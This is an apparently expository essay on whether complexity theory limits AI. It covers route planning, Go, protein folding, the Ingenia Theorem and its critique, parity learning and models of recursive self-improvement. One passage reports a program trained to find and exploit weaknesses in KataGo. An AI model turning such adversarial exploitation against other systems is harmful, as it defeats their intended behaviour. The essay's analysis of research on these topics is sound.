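Models need to learn separate skills before they practice combining them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters learned the separate skills by imitation and then practiced combining them through reinforcement learning. It scored 37 percent on the hardest test of new combinations, compared with 10 percent for a model that had only imitated solutions to combined problems.

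If a model has to see a fixed share of all pairs of skills in training, the number of pairs it needs grows quadratically with the number of skills. If it has to see each skill with only ten others, the number grows linearly, and 1,000 skills take 5,000 pairs, about 1 percent of the total. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives some support to the second, more favorable case. It removed from training every problem that reused intermediate results in a particular way, and performance on longer problems of that kind fell. Putting back short examples restored most of the lost performance and worked better than putting back long ones.

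The variety of combinations in the training data also seems to matter more than the amount of data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators handled new combinations better after training on more distinct combinations, and that adding more examples of the same combinations helped less.

Models trained on only a few combinations of skills can do much worse on new combinations. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested four robot-control models that had learned to pick up certain objects and put them in certain places. The models succeeded in 88.8 to 97.4 percent of attempts at the six pairings they had practiced, but in only 2.0 to 50.9 percent of attempts at five new pairings of the same objects and places.

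*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes a small trial in which robots had to place a bookmark and then a pen on an open book. An agent based on a leading general-purpose model succeeded in all ten attempts without a demonstration, while two specialized robot models failed every time. The specialized models had been trained to place the bookmark on a book but not the pen, so the trial tested a new skill as well as a new combination.

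## Proofs of intractability, from route planning to learning human-like behaviour

Counting combinations shows how large a problem space is, but a good method may not need to search all of it. Complexity theory gives a stronger reason for pessimism about NP-hard problems, because a fast method for every instance of one of them would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems, which researchers have failed to find despite decades of work. Some critics cite such results as evidence that AI can't become much more capable than people. One group has used them to argue that no machine can feasibly learn to behave like a person.

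### The shortest route

The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. The starting city doesn't matter, the other n − 1 cities can come in any order, and reversing a trip doesn't change its length, so there are (n − 1)!/2 routes. A brute-force search compares them all.

Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method in 1962. Suppose two partial trips start in London, pass through Paris and Rome in different orders, and end in Berlin. Both have the same cities left to visit, so the longer one can't be part of the shortest trip. The method therefore keeps only the shortest partial trip for each combination of visited cities and last city. There are at most n × 2ⁿ of these combinations, and each takes at most n comparisons, which gives about n²2ⁿ steps.

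| Cities | Routes to compare by brute force | Steps with the Held-Karp method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | about 100,000 |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁶² | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ | 1 × 10³⁴ |

Using the Held-Karp method, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about three seconds to find the shortest route through 50 cities, but about 400 million years for 100 cities. A method that solved every instance of this problem in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which means that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP.

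Even so, in 2006 a team that included William Cook found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this case to show that a worst-case result may reveal little about the instances people want to solve.

Cook's team started with an easier problem, in which a trip may use a fraction of a link between two cities as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. Its best solution is never longer than the shortest real trip, so it gives a lower bound. The program then raised the bound by adding rules that every real trip obeys, such as that at least two links must connect any group of cities to the rest. When these rules weren't enough, the program split the problem into two cases, one with a particular link and one without it. Once the bound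 reached the length of the best known trip, that trip had to be the shortest. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, and produced the kind of proof that Sikka and Sikka considered too hard for one AI agent to check for another.

The lower bound is useful even if it never reaches the length of the best known trip. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, Branwen cites a route that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest one, or 474 meters in every 1,000 kilometers. A delivery company would hardly notice the difference, but finding the shortest route could take an enormous amount of computation.

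How well a fast method can approximate the shortest route depends on the distances. If going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. If the distances can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within any fixed percentage of the shortest unless P = NP.

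Branwen lists several other ways around a worst-case result. Programmers often prefer Quicksort to merge sort because it is usually faster, although its worst case is quadratic and merge sort's is not. They can also use a specialized method. Any method that sorts by comparing items needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, but one designed for numbers of limited length can sort them digit by digit in linear time. Sometimes it is easiest to change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor.

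### Go and protein folding

In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that, under one common version of the rules of Go, the time needed to determine the winner of a position grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. This holds whether or not P equals NP. But people play on a board of one fixed size, with 19 lines in each direction, and the theorem describes growth across board sizes, so it doesn't give a minimum time for any single size. A player also only has to beat the opponent, which is much easier than playing perfectly.

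DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one at Go in 2016. Its neural networks picked out promising moves, so it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Such programs can still lose to an opponent that searches for their worst cases. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. The second program, which human amateurs could beat, won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo.

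The computer scientist Ramez Naam, whose argument Branwen criticizes, gave protein folding as an example of a problem that grows too quickly for AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard even in simplified models that place the amino acids on a grid. But in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of roughly two-thirds of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

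AlphaFold 2 relies on what it learned from the known structures of many thousands of proteins, and on clues from the sequences of related proteins, rather than searching every possible shape. Natural proteins are also a favorable selection of chains, because evolution tends to keep those that fold reliably. A real molecule can't pass through all its possible shapes either, so a protein whose lowest-energy shape was very hard to find would probably not reach it in a living cell.

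### Problems that stay hard

In the logic problem 3-SAT, each clause lists three yes-or-no variables and a value for each. The task is to assign values to all the variables so that at least one in every clause matches its listed value. The problem is NP-hard, but Branwen notes that solvers handle planning problems with millions of variables and clauses.

Random formulas are much harder. Any given assignment of values violates a random clause with probability 1/8. With n variables and r clauses per variable, the average number of solutions is therefore

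2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn),

which falls below 1 when r exceeds about 5.19. Most formulas lose their last solution earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, because a few formulas with a huge number of solutions raise the average. With 300 variables, the average at that density is still about 10¹⁶, although roughly half of the formulas have no solution at all.

Exact solvers are slowest near this critical density, where they have to follow many assignments a long way before ruling them out. Solutions are plentiful when there are fewer clauses, and contradictions appear sooner when there are more. Proving that a random formula near the critical density has no solution becomes impractical at several hundred variables, because the formula lacks the regularities that make industrial ones manageable. Finding a solution can be easier. A method from statistical physics finds solutions to formulas with a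 million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, slightly below the critical density.

Cryptographers design ciphers to have no exploitable structure. The smallest version of AES, a widely used cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Trying them all at 10¹⁸ keys a second would take about 10 trillion years. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but researchers have not found one that is close to practical despite decades of attempts.

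The security of another cipher, the one-time pad, doesn't depend on any conjecture. It combines the message with a secret random key of the same length, which the sender uses only once. Every possible message of that length corresponds to some key, so an intercepted text that stands for HELLO under one key stands for PARIS under another. Without the key, the text provides no evidence for one over the other, and extra computing power can't change this.

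*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because NP-hardness rules out only a single method that is fast on every instance. The author accepts in the comments that some ciphers may resist even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but doubts that this would matter much, since such a system could achieve its goals in other ways. A commenter objects that shortcuts around hard problems introduce uncertainty, which accumulates over a long plan.

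The history of espionage offers some support for looking for ways around encryption. Branwen points out that the US National Security Agency has tapped private cables, intercepted computers in the mail to install hardware bugs, and used legal orders to obtain keys, none of which requires breaking the cipher. A spy can therefore get a particular message that a codebreaker can't, but only if the sender has made a mistake somewhere else.

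### From hard problems to weak AI

In Branwen's reconstruction of the argument for weak AI, most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, and an agent can solve such tasks only when they are small. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals, so its rewards are only slightly greater and the long-term consequences are small. Even a very capable AI would then make little difference. Naam used an argument of this kind against rapid self-improvement by AI. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear running out of work.

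Branwen considers every premise either questionable or false. The first leaves out the difference between solving all instances exactly and solving typical ones well enough, as is done with routes, Go and proteins. Myhrvold's own examples of what AI does well, chess and Go, are hard problems in the same technical sense as those he thinks will protect human work.

Branwen disputes the premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, pointing out that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Better code and specialized chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and an agent with more money can buy more machines. This reply is less convincing for problems whose solution time grows exponentially. With the Held-Karp method, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time, and going from 50 cities to 100 takes 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times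 as many steps.

Branwen also disputes that small advantages bring only small rewards. A slightly stronger chess player can win far more than half of the decisive games in a long match, and the winnings from one success can pay for the next attempt. Many copies of an AI system can also run at once. Whether such gains add up to something large depends on the environment, which complexity theory doesn't describe.

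Refuting any one premise is enough to defeat the argument, though AI could still turn out to be weak for another reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, raises a more basic objection. If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all ordinary digital computers and plausibly to human brains as well, so it can't show that people will keep an advantage over machines. A machine could outdo people without solving every NP-hard problem. It would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

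Systems that share a limit can also differ in what they can do below it. Branwen gives the example of an ant that, with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, might in principle work out what people are doing, though no real ant ever will.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

The examples so far concern problems an AI system might have to solve. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply complexity theory to the task of building the system. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they claim that no feasible method of learning from data can find one.

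They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her data contain no errors or bias. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can draw as many examples as she has time for.

In the formal version, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, each situation s is a string of n bits and each behavior is a string from a finite set B. For each situation, some subset Bₛ of the behaviors is human-like. A distribution D determines how often situations occur and which behaviors accompany them. The engineer can draw samples from D and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

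Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior is human-like. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are two possible behaviors, one of which is human-like, and the margin is 1/n², then for n = 100 the program only has to be right 50.01 percent of the time. The method's probability of finding such a program only has to meet a similar condition.

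To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of samples, each with an n-bit string x and a one-bit answer y, and a promise that one of two statements is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart.

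Now suppose someone has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We can give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each x as a situation, each y as a behavior, and K equal to k. We run the method many times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually produce one that beats chance. For example, if it succeeds in one run out of 100, the probability that 2,000 runs all fail is about 2 in a billion. Testing on 100,000 new samples is more than enough to distinguish a program that is right 51 percent of the time from a coin toss. If no program can beat chance, the best one won't either. We can therefore tell from the best program's score which statement is true.

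The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Neither can exist unless NP-hard problems have fast methods. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

They argue from the theorem that any system engineers produce in the next few decades will fail to match human behavior even approximately, and will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They say such systems are at best "decoys" that look human only in undemanding tests. They extend the argument to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. If engineers could produce each ability quickly and also combine them quickly, they would have a fast method for producing the whole, which the theorem rules out.

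Van Rooij and colleagues still see a role for AI in cognitive science. They want cognitive scientists to use computational ideas to develop theories of the mind, but they reject the assumption that building something that behaves like a mind is enough to explain the mind. They also object to companies that present human-level AI as inevitable. They argue that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed needs a method that finds its target in a realistic time.

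### Which distributions the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The informal description defines D as the distribution of human behavior, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The reduction depends on this generality because it gives the learning method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which are unrelated to human behavior. A method that works well on human behavior may fail on those samples, in which case there is no contradiction.

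Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below a certain value.

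The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from *every* distribution of this kind. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but apparently infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy compares extending the result to human behavior with calling a particular logic formula intractable because 3-SAT is NP-hard. The formula might have only two variables per clause. A clause "A or B" then means "if not A, then B", and a program can follow these implications from variable to variable and decide in linear time whether they lead to a contradiction.

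The same gap undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face. Perfect data and a low standard make her task easier, but having to handle any distribution makes it harder.

It would be difficult to prove that learning human behavior alone is intractable. Complexity theory measures how the work grows over a family of problems, and human behavior is a single distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program generates it, so a method could ignore the data and print that program in almost no time. This isn't practical, because no engineer knows the program, but it means that any proof of intractability has to cover many distributions, and its conclusion then applies to the hardest of them. The argument about storage had the same restriction, since a programmer could write one fixed collection of facts into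 a model's design.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample in polynomial time. This restriction still allows distributions that consist mostly of meaningless strings, or in which each "behavior" is the output of a cryptographic function. The appendix, as Guerzhoy quotes it, requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". A summary of a workshop talk by van Rooij in the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) states the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification concerns the programs the engineer considers, whereas Guerzhoy's objection is about the data. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the original conclusion in 2026.

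A better defense would be that human behavior is nearly arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can deal with an unlimited range of situations, and a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm. If the data included the results of enough different algorithms, some of them might be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people may only carry out algorithms close to known ones, so the instructions, or even working computer code, could be in the data too. It is also easy to make a task unlearnable by withholding information. For example, no one can learn to predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad if the pad stays secret, but we learn nothing interesting about human thought from this.

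The theorem is not specific to machines, yet children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. So either their data are much easier than the worst case, or they start with assumptions that suit the data, perhaps as a result of evolution. An artificial learner could have the same advantages.

Existing systems also seem to meet the theorem's very low standard for at least one kind of behavior. Suppose the situation is the beginning of a text and the behavior is the next token. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would be right about once in 128,000 attempts, and language models do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about what happens as n grows, so success with texts of today's length doesn't contradict it. But in that case, the theorem also doesn't imply that existing systems must fail.

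Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behavior. The theorem doesn't settle whether they can.

### No free lunch

Some writers draw a similar conclusion from an older result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. It states that if we average over all possible functions, every learning method is equally accurate on inputs it hasn't seen.

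Suppose a function gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the eight three-bit strings, and a learner has seen six of the answers. Four functions fit this data, one for each possible pair of remaining answers (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no). Whatever the learner predicts, it gets an average of one of the two answers right across these four functions. The same reasoning works for strings of any length, so no method can beat guessing on this average.

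The average gives equal weight to every function, and almost all functions are indistinguishable from random noise. For inputs of 20 bits, there are 2^1,048,576 functions. Programs shorter than a million bits can describe fewer than 2^1,000,000 of them, or less than 1 in 2^48,000. Anything that people would want a machine to learn, such as recognizing faces or translating French, very probably belongs to that minority. As with the Ingenia Theorem, the result is about a huge collection of tasks and doesn't imply the same conclusion for a particular one.

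Learning works when the learner favors the right kind of function, a preference called its *inductive bias*. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human-like AI would have to deal with the possibility that some learner has a suitable bias for human behavior. No theorem rules out such a learner, though we may never find one. Citing David Hume, he adds that whether learning from experience works at all depends on what the universe happens to be like, so an argument against it has to include evidence about our universe.

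A preference for short programs is enough to get around the no-free-lunch theorem, but not the Ingenia Theorem, which applies even if a short, efficient program fits the data perfectly. For example, a cipher with a fixed secret key takes only a few lines of code, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. So even if human behavior has a short description, the learner still needs some way of finding it from the data.

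### Learning parity with and without the steps

Whether a learner can find a description also depends on what the data contain. Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s among ten particular bits is even. The learner isn't told which ten. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten bits, but 60 examples are almost certain to rule out all the wrong ones, because each wrong set fits a given example with probability one half. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the right set, but finding it is difficult.

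A learner can't approach the answer gradually, because every wrong set of bits gives predictions that are right only half the time. Even if the learner has identified nine of the ten bits, the missing one reverses the answer in half of all cases. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network's parameters, follows small improvements, and here there are hardly any. In 1993 Michael Kearns proved that learners that use only averages over the data, not individual examples, can't learn parity efficiently. The search task that Wikum and colleagues constructed is hard for the same kind of learner.

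Now suppose that each example also includes the worked steps. The first gives the parity of two of the ten bits, the second combines that result with a third bit, and so on, for nine steps. Each step depends on only two items, so a learner can test every pair. The first step has 4,950 possible pairs of bits. Each result is then added to the list of items, so the last step has 5,778 possible pairs, and the nine steps together have about 48,000. The right pair always gives the correct result, while a wrong pair gives it half the time, so 30 examples are normally enough to identify the right pair.

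| What the learner can use | Work needed for 10 bits out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answers only, testing one set at a time | up to 1.7 × 10¹³ sets |
| Answers only, solving equations | about a million steps |
| Answers and worked steps | about 48,000 pairs |
| Answers to questions it chooses | 100 questions |

In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that neural networks can efficiently learn parity through gradient-based training when the examples include the intermediate results. They can't do so from the answers alone. This fits the finding by Bai and colleagues that their small transformers learned multiplication with the help of written steps.

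The second row of the table shows that parity isn't hard for every learner. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 100 are usually enough to find the ten bits by ordinary algebra. But one wrong answer can ruin the solution. If 10 percent of the answers are wrong, the best known methods for parities of any number of bits take almost exponential time, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on this difficulty.

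The task is much easier for a learner that can ask questions. It can submit a string with a single 1 and compare the answer with the one for a string of all 0s. If the answers differ, that bit matters. One hundred such questions identify all ten bits that matter. Dr. Ingenia can only draw samples, but a real engineer can run an experiment or ask people what they would do in a new situation.

The proof of the Ingenia Theorem uses behaviors of a single bit, with no record of how anyone arrived at them. Real data include textbooks, worked examples and computer code as well as answers. Guerzhoy notes that people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper to carry out a long algorithm. People are therefore most likely to write down the steps that are hardest to do in their heads.

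## Whether quadratic difficulty stops AI from improving AI

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Ramez Naam, who gave protein folding as an example of a problem that grows too quickly for AI, argued in 2014 that designing minds is probably another. The fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry take on the order of N² steps, and Naam assumed by analogy that designing intelligence might be an N² problem.

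### Where the 70 percent comes from

In the original post, as quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam claims that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This figure follows if designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work and a designer of intelligence I can do I units in the time available. An AI of intelligence 2 can then do two units of work, enough to design a successor of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is about 71 percent of its own intelligence.

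By the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could only have built an AI of intelligence 1, not 2. An updated version of Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* has different figures. The first successor is 40 percent more intelligent than the AI that designed it, the next gains 19 percent, and intelligence levels off at double that of the first AI. We can reproduce these figures by assuming that designing an AI of intelligence I takes I²/4 units of work, so that the team's one unit is enough for an AI of intelligence 2. The successors then have intelligence 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4. The limit is 4 because a designer of intelligence 4 does four units of work, just enough to design another AI of intelligence 4.

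In response to the 70 percent figure, Gwern Branwen argues that an AI could copy itself with little effort, producing a successor 100 percent as intelligent. Branwen also objects that the argument holds resources fixed. If each improvement takes more computation than the last, an AI can look for more computers.

The ceiling of 4 also depends on every designer starting from scratch. If each designer builds on the previous design and does only the work needed to improve it, the successors have intelligence 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6, and the gain per generation approaches 2. Even when designers start from scratch, giving every generation twice as much time raises the ceiling to 8. The limit in Naam's example therefore comes from the deadline and from discarding earlier work, not from the quadratic difficulty.

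Branwen adds that improvement doesn't have to continue forever to matter. Humans have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, but people have still changed the world far more than cats have.

### When growth slows and when it explodes

In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the dispute to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely. In Naam's argument, the important unknowns are how quickly the work gets harder and how quickly better systems can do it.

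Suppose that reaching level I takes I^k units of work in total, and that systems at level I do I^a units a year. The total work done then rises at the rate I^a. By the chain rule, it also rises at the rate kI^(k−1) × dI/dt, so

dI/dt = I^(a−k+1)/k.

With quadratic difficulty (k = 2) and a work rate proportional to intelligence (a = 1), the exponent is zero, so the level rises by half a unit every year. The table keeps k = 2 and varies a.

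| a | Exponent | Type of growth | Years from level 1 to 10 | Years from level 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Slowing | 99 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 0 | Linear | 18 | 198 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Faster than linear | 8.6 | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 2 | Explosive | 1.8 | 1.98 |

In the last row, the formula reaches infinity after two years. In general, growth is slower than exponential when a is less than k, exponential when they are equal, and explosive when a is greater. Quadratic difficulty slows growth but doesn't cap it, even when a is zero and people do all the work at a constant rate. Similarly, the loss of language models kept falling as width increased, although each doubling of width took nearly six times as many parameters.

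Capability can grow without a ceiling and still grow too slowly to matter. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists growth patterns for many such equations. With an exponent of −999, capability grows as t^0.001, which has no upper limit, but each doubling multiplies the total elapsed time by 2^1000.

The value of a depends on how many copies of a system can run, as well as how intelligent each copy is. If a system needs half as much computation, twice as many copies can run on the same chips, and if it earns money, that money can buy more chips. If doubling intelligence doubles both the work each copy does and the number of copies, a is 2, and quadratic difficulty gives exponential growth. If copies duplicate each other's work, a is lower.

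The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If we replace I with J = I², the quadratic cost becomes linear, but a is also halved, so the comparison between a and k stays the same. We therefore learn little from calling intelligence an N² problem unless we also know the work rate on the same scale.

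Naam offers the chip maker Intel as evidence. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors to design better processors, but the time chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant. A constant doubling time is still exponential growth, which his ceiling would rule out. But using better chips to design chips wasn't enough to sustain that growth. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace of chip improvement took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

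### More combinations, better solutions

A larger problem space takes more work to search fully, but it also contains better solutions. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), the economist Charles Jones shows how these effects can balance. In his model, an idea is a recipe that combines some of N ingredients, so there are 2ᴺ possible recipes, each with a random quality.

Suppose the probability that a recipe's quality exceeds x is e^(−x). Among K recipes, we expect Ke^(−x) to exceed x. This number falls to one when x = ln K, so the best recipe has a quality of about ln K. With N ingredients, K = 2ᴺ, so the best quality is about N ln 2, or 0.69N. Good recipes get exponentially rarer as the standard rises, but the number of recipes also grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, so each new ingredient adds the same amount to the best recipe's quality.

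With 100 ingredients, the best single ingredient has a quality of about 4.6, the best pair 8.5, and the best combination of any size 69. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best combination of any size.

The calculation assumes that someone finds the best recipe. A laboratory that tests a million recipes at random can expect the best of them to have a quality of only about 14, and testing 1,000 times as many adds about 7. Finding the best combination can be NP-hard, although good methods often get close without trying every candidate. The benefit of a larger problem space to AI research therefore depends on how well human or AI researchers can pick out promising combinations before testing them.

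### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, developers have to train and test a model before it can help build its successor. Forethought, a research organization, calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

If the generation time has a minimum, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. For example, adding I² in every round produces doubly exponential growth, whereas the same rule in continuous time would reach infinity at a finite date.

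Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite. In a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, chips double in speed in two years, AI researchers running on the faster chips complete the next doubling in one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take four years in total. But if the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, so capability stays finite at every date regardless of how much each round adds.

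Forethought thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, since training runs and new chip-making technology take time. It describes a plausible path on which progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, settles into faster exponential growth once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off. Even without an explosion, progress could be dangerously fast, since a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

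### How far away the physical limits are

Physical limits would eventually stop growth of any kind. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how far away those limits are in *effective compute*, which counts better software as additional computing power.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
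|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹² times |
| Better chip technology | about 10⁶ times |
| More chips, using solar energy on Earth | about 10⁵ times |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | about 10¹⁴ times |

The software estimate starts from the 10²⁴ operations that a human brain performs while a person grows up. The note assumed that a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement before training is as efficient as human learning. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might multiply that improvement by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. The figure of 10¹² is the middle of the resulting range, 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, so it depends heavily on judgment.

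The chip estimate has a firmer basis. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. At ten erasures per arithmetic operation, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ on current chips. The current way of making chips probably allows only a 200-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

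For chip production, Forethought multiplies a possible 100-fold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power on Earth. Combined with the gains from software and chip technology, this gives a total increase of about 10²³-fold. These limits are so distant that shortages of money, data or electricity are likely to slow progress long before physics does.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

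Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback in current AI research. They ask whether there would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress speeds up as AI gets better even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. This requires

(returns to research) × (research gain per point) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

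The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Efficiency here is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, measured on a logarithmic scale. In Epoch's data, a model gains about 6.5 points each time training computation rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for every factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues assume that making algorithms more efficient by some factor raises the score as much as increasing training computation by the same factor.

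*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes returns to research with an exponent r, where doubling research input multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Quadratic difficulty corresponds to r = 1/2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives r = 1. At that value, progress accelerates only if each additional index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

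Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at no more than about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that its models make them four times as productive, which is equivalent to a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase over the same 16 points. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

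In the growth model above, with efficiency as the scale, k is about 1 and a is at most 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. If people and computing power stopped increasing, progress would continue but slower than exponentially.

This conclusion depends on the estimate of k. If research effort triples each year, the total work also triples, so k = ln 3/ln g, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of g, which differ widely.

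| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Implied k | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 2.7 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 1.2 | 18% |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 0.9 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 0.5 | 7% |

Naam's k = 2 lies within this range. At the other end, a tenfold yearly gain would put the threshold at 7 percent, below the reported 9 percent. The measurements are therefore too uncertain to show whether AI research is now above or below the threshold.

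The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, during which the models became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19 percent per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In *Economics of recursive self improvement*, a July note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

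### What could stop an acceleration

An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts, because AI may improve only part of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the other half of the cost remains, so efficiency can at most double. Unlike quadratic difficulty, this sets a ceiling on efficiency, though improving the other step would raise it.

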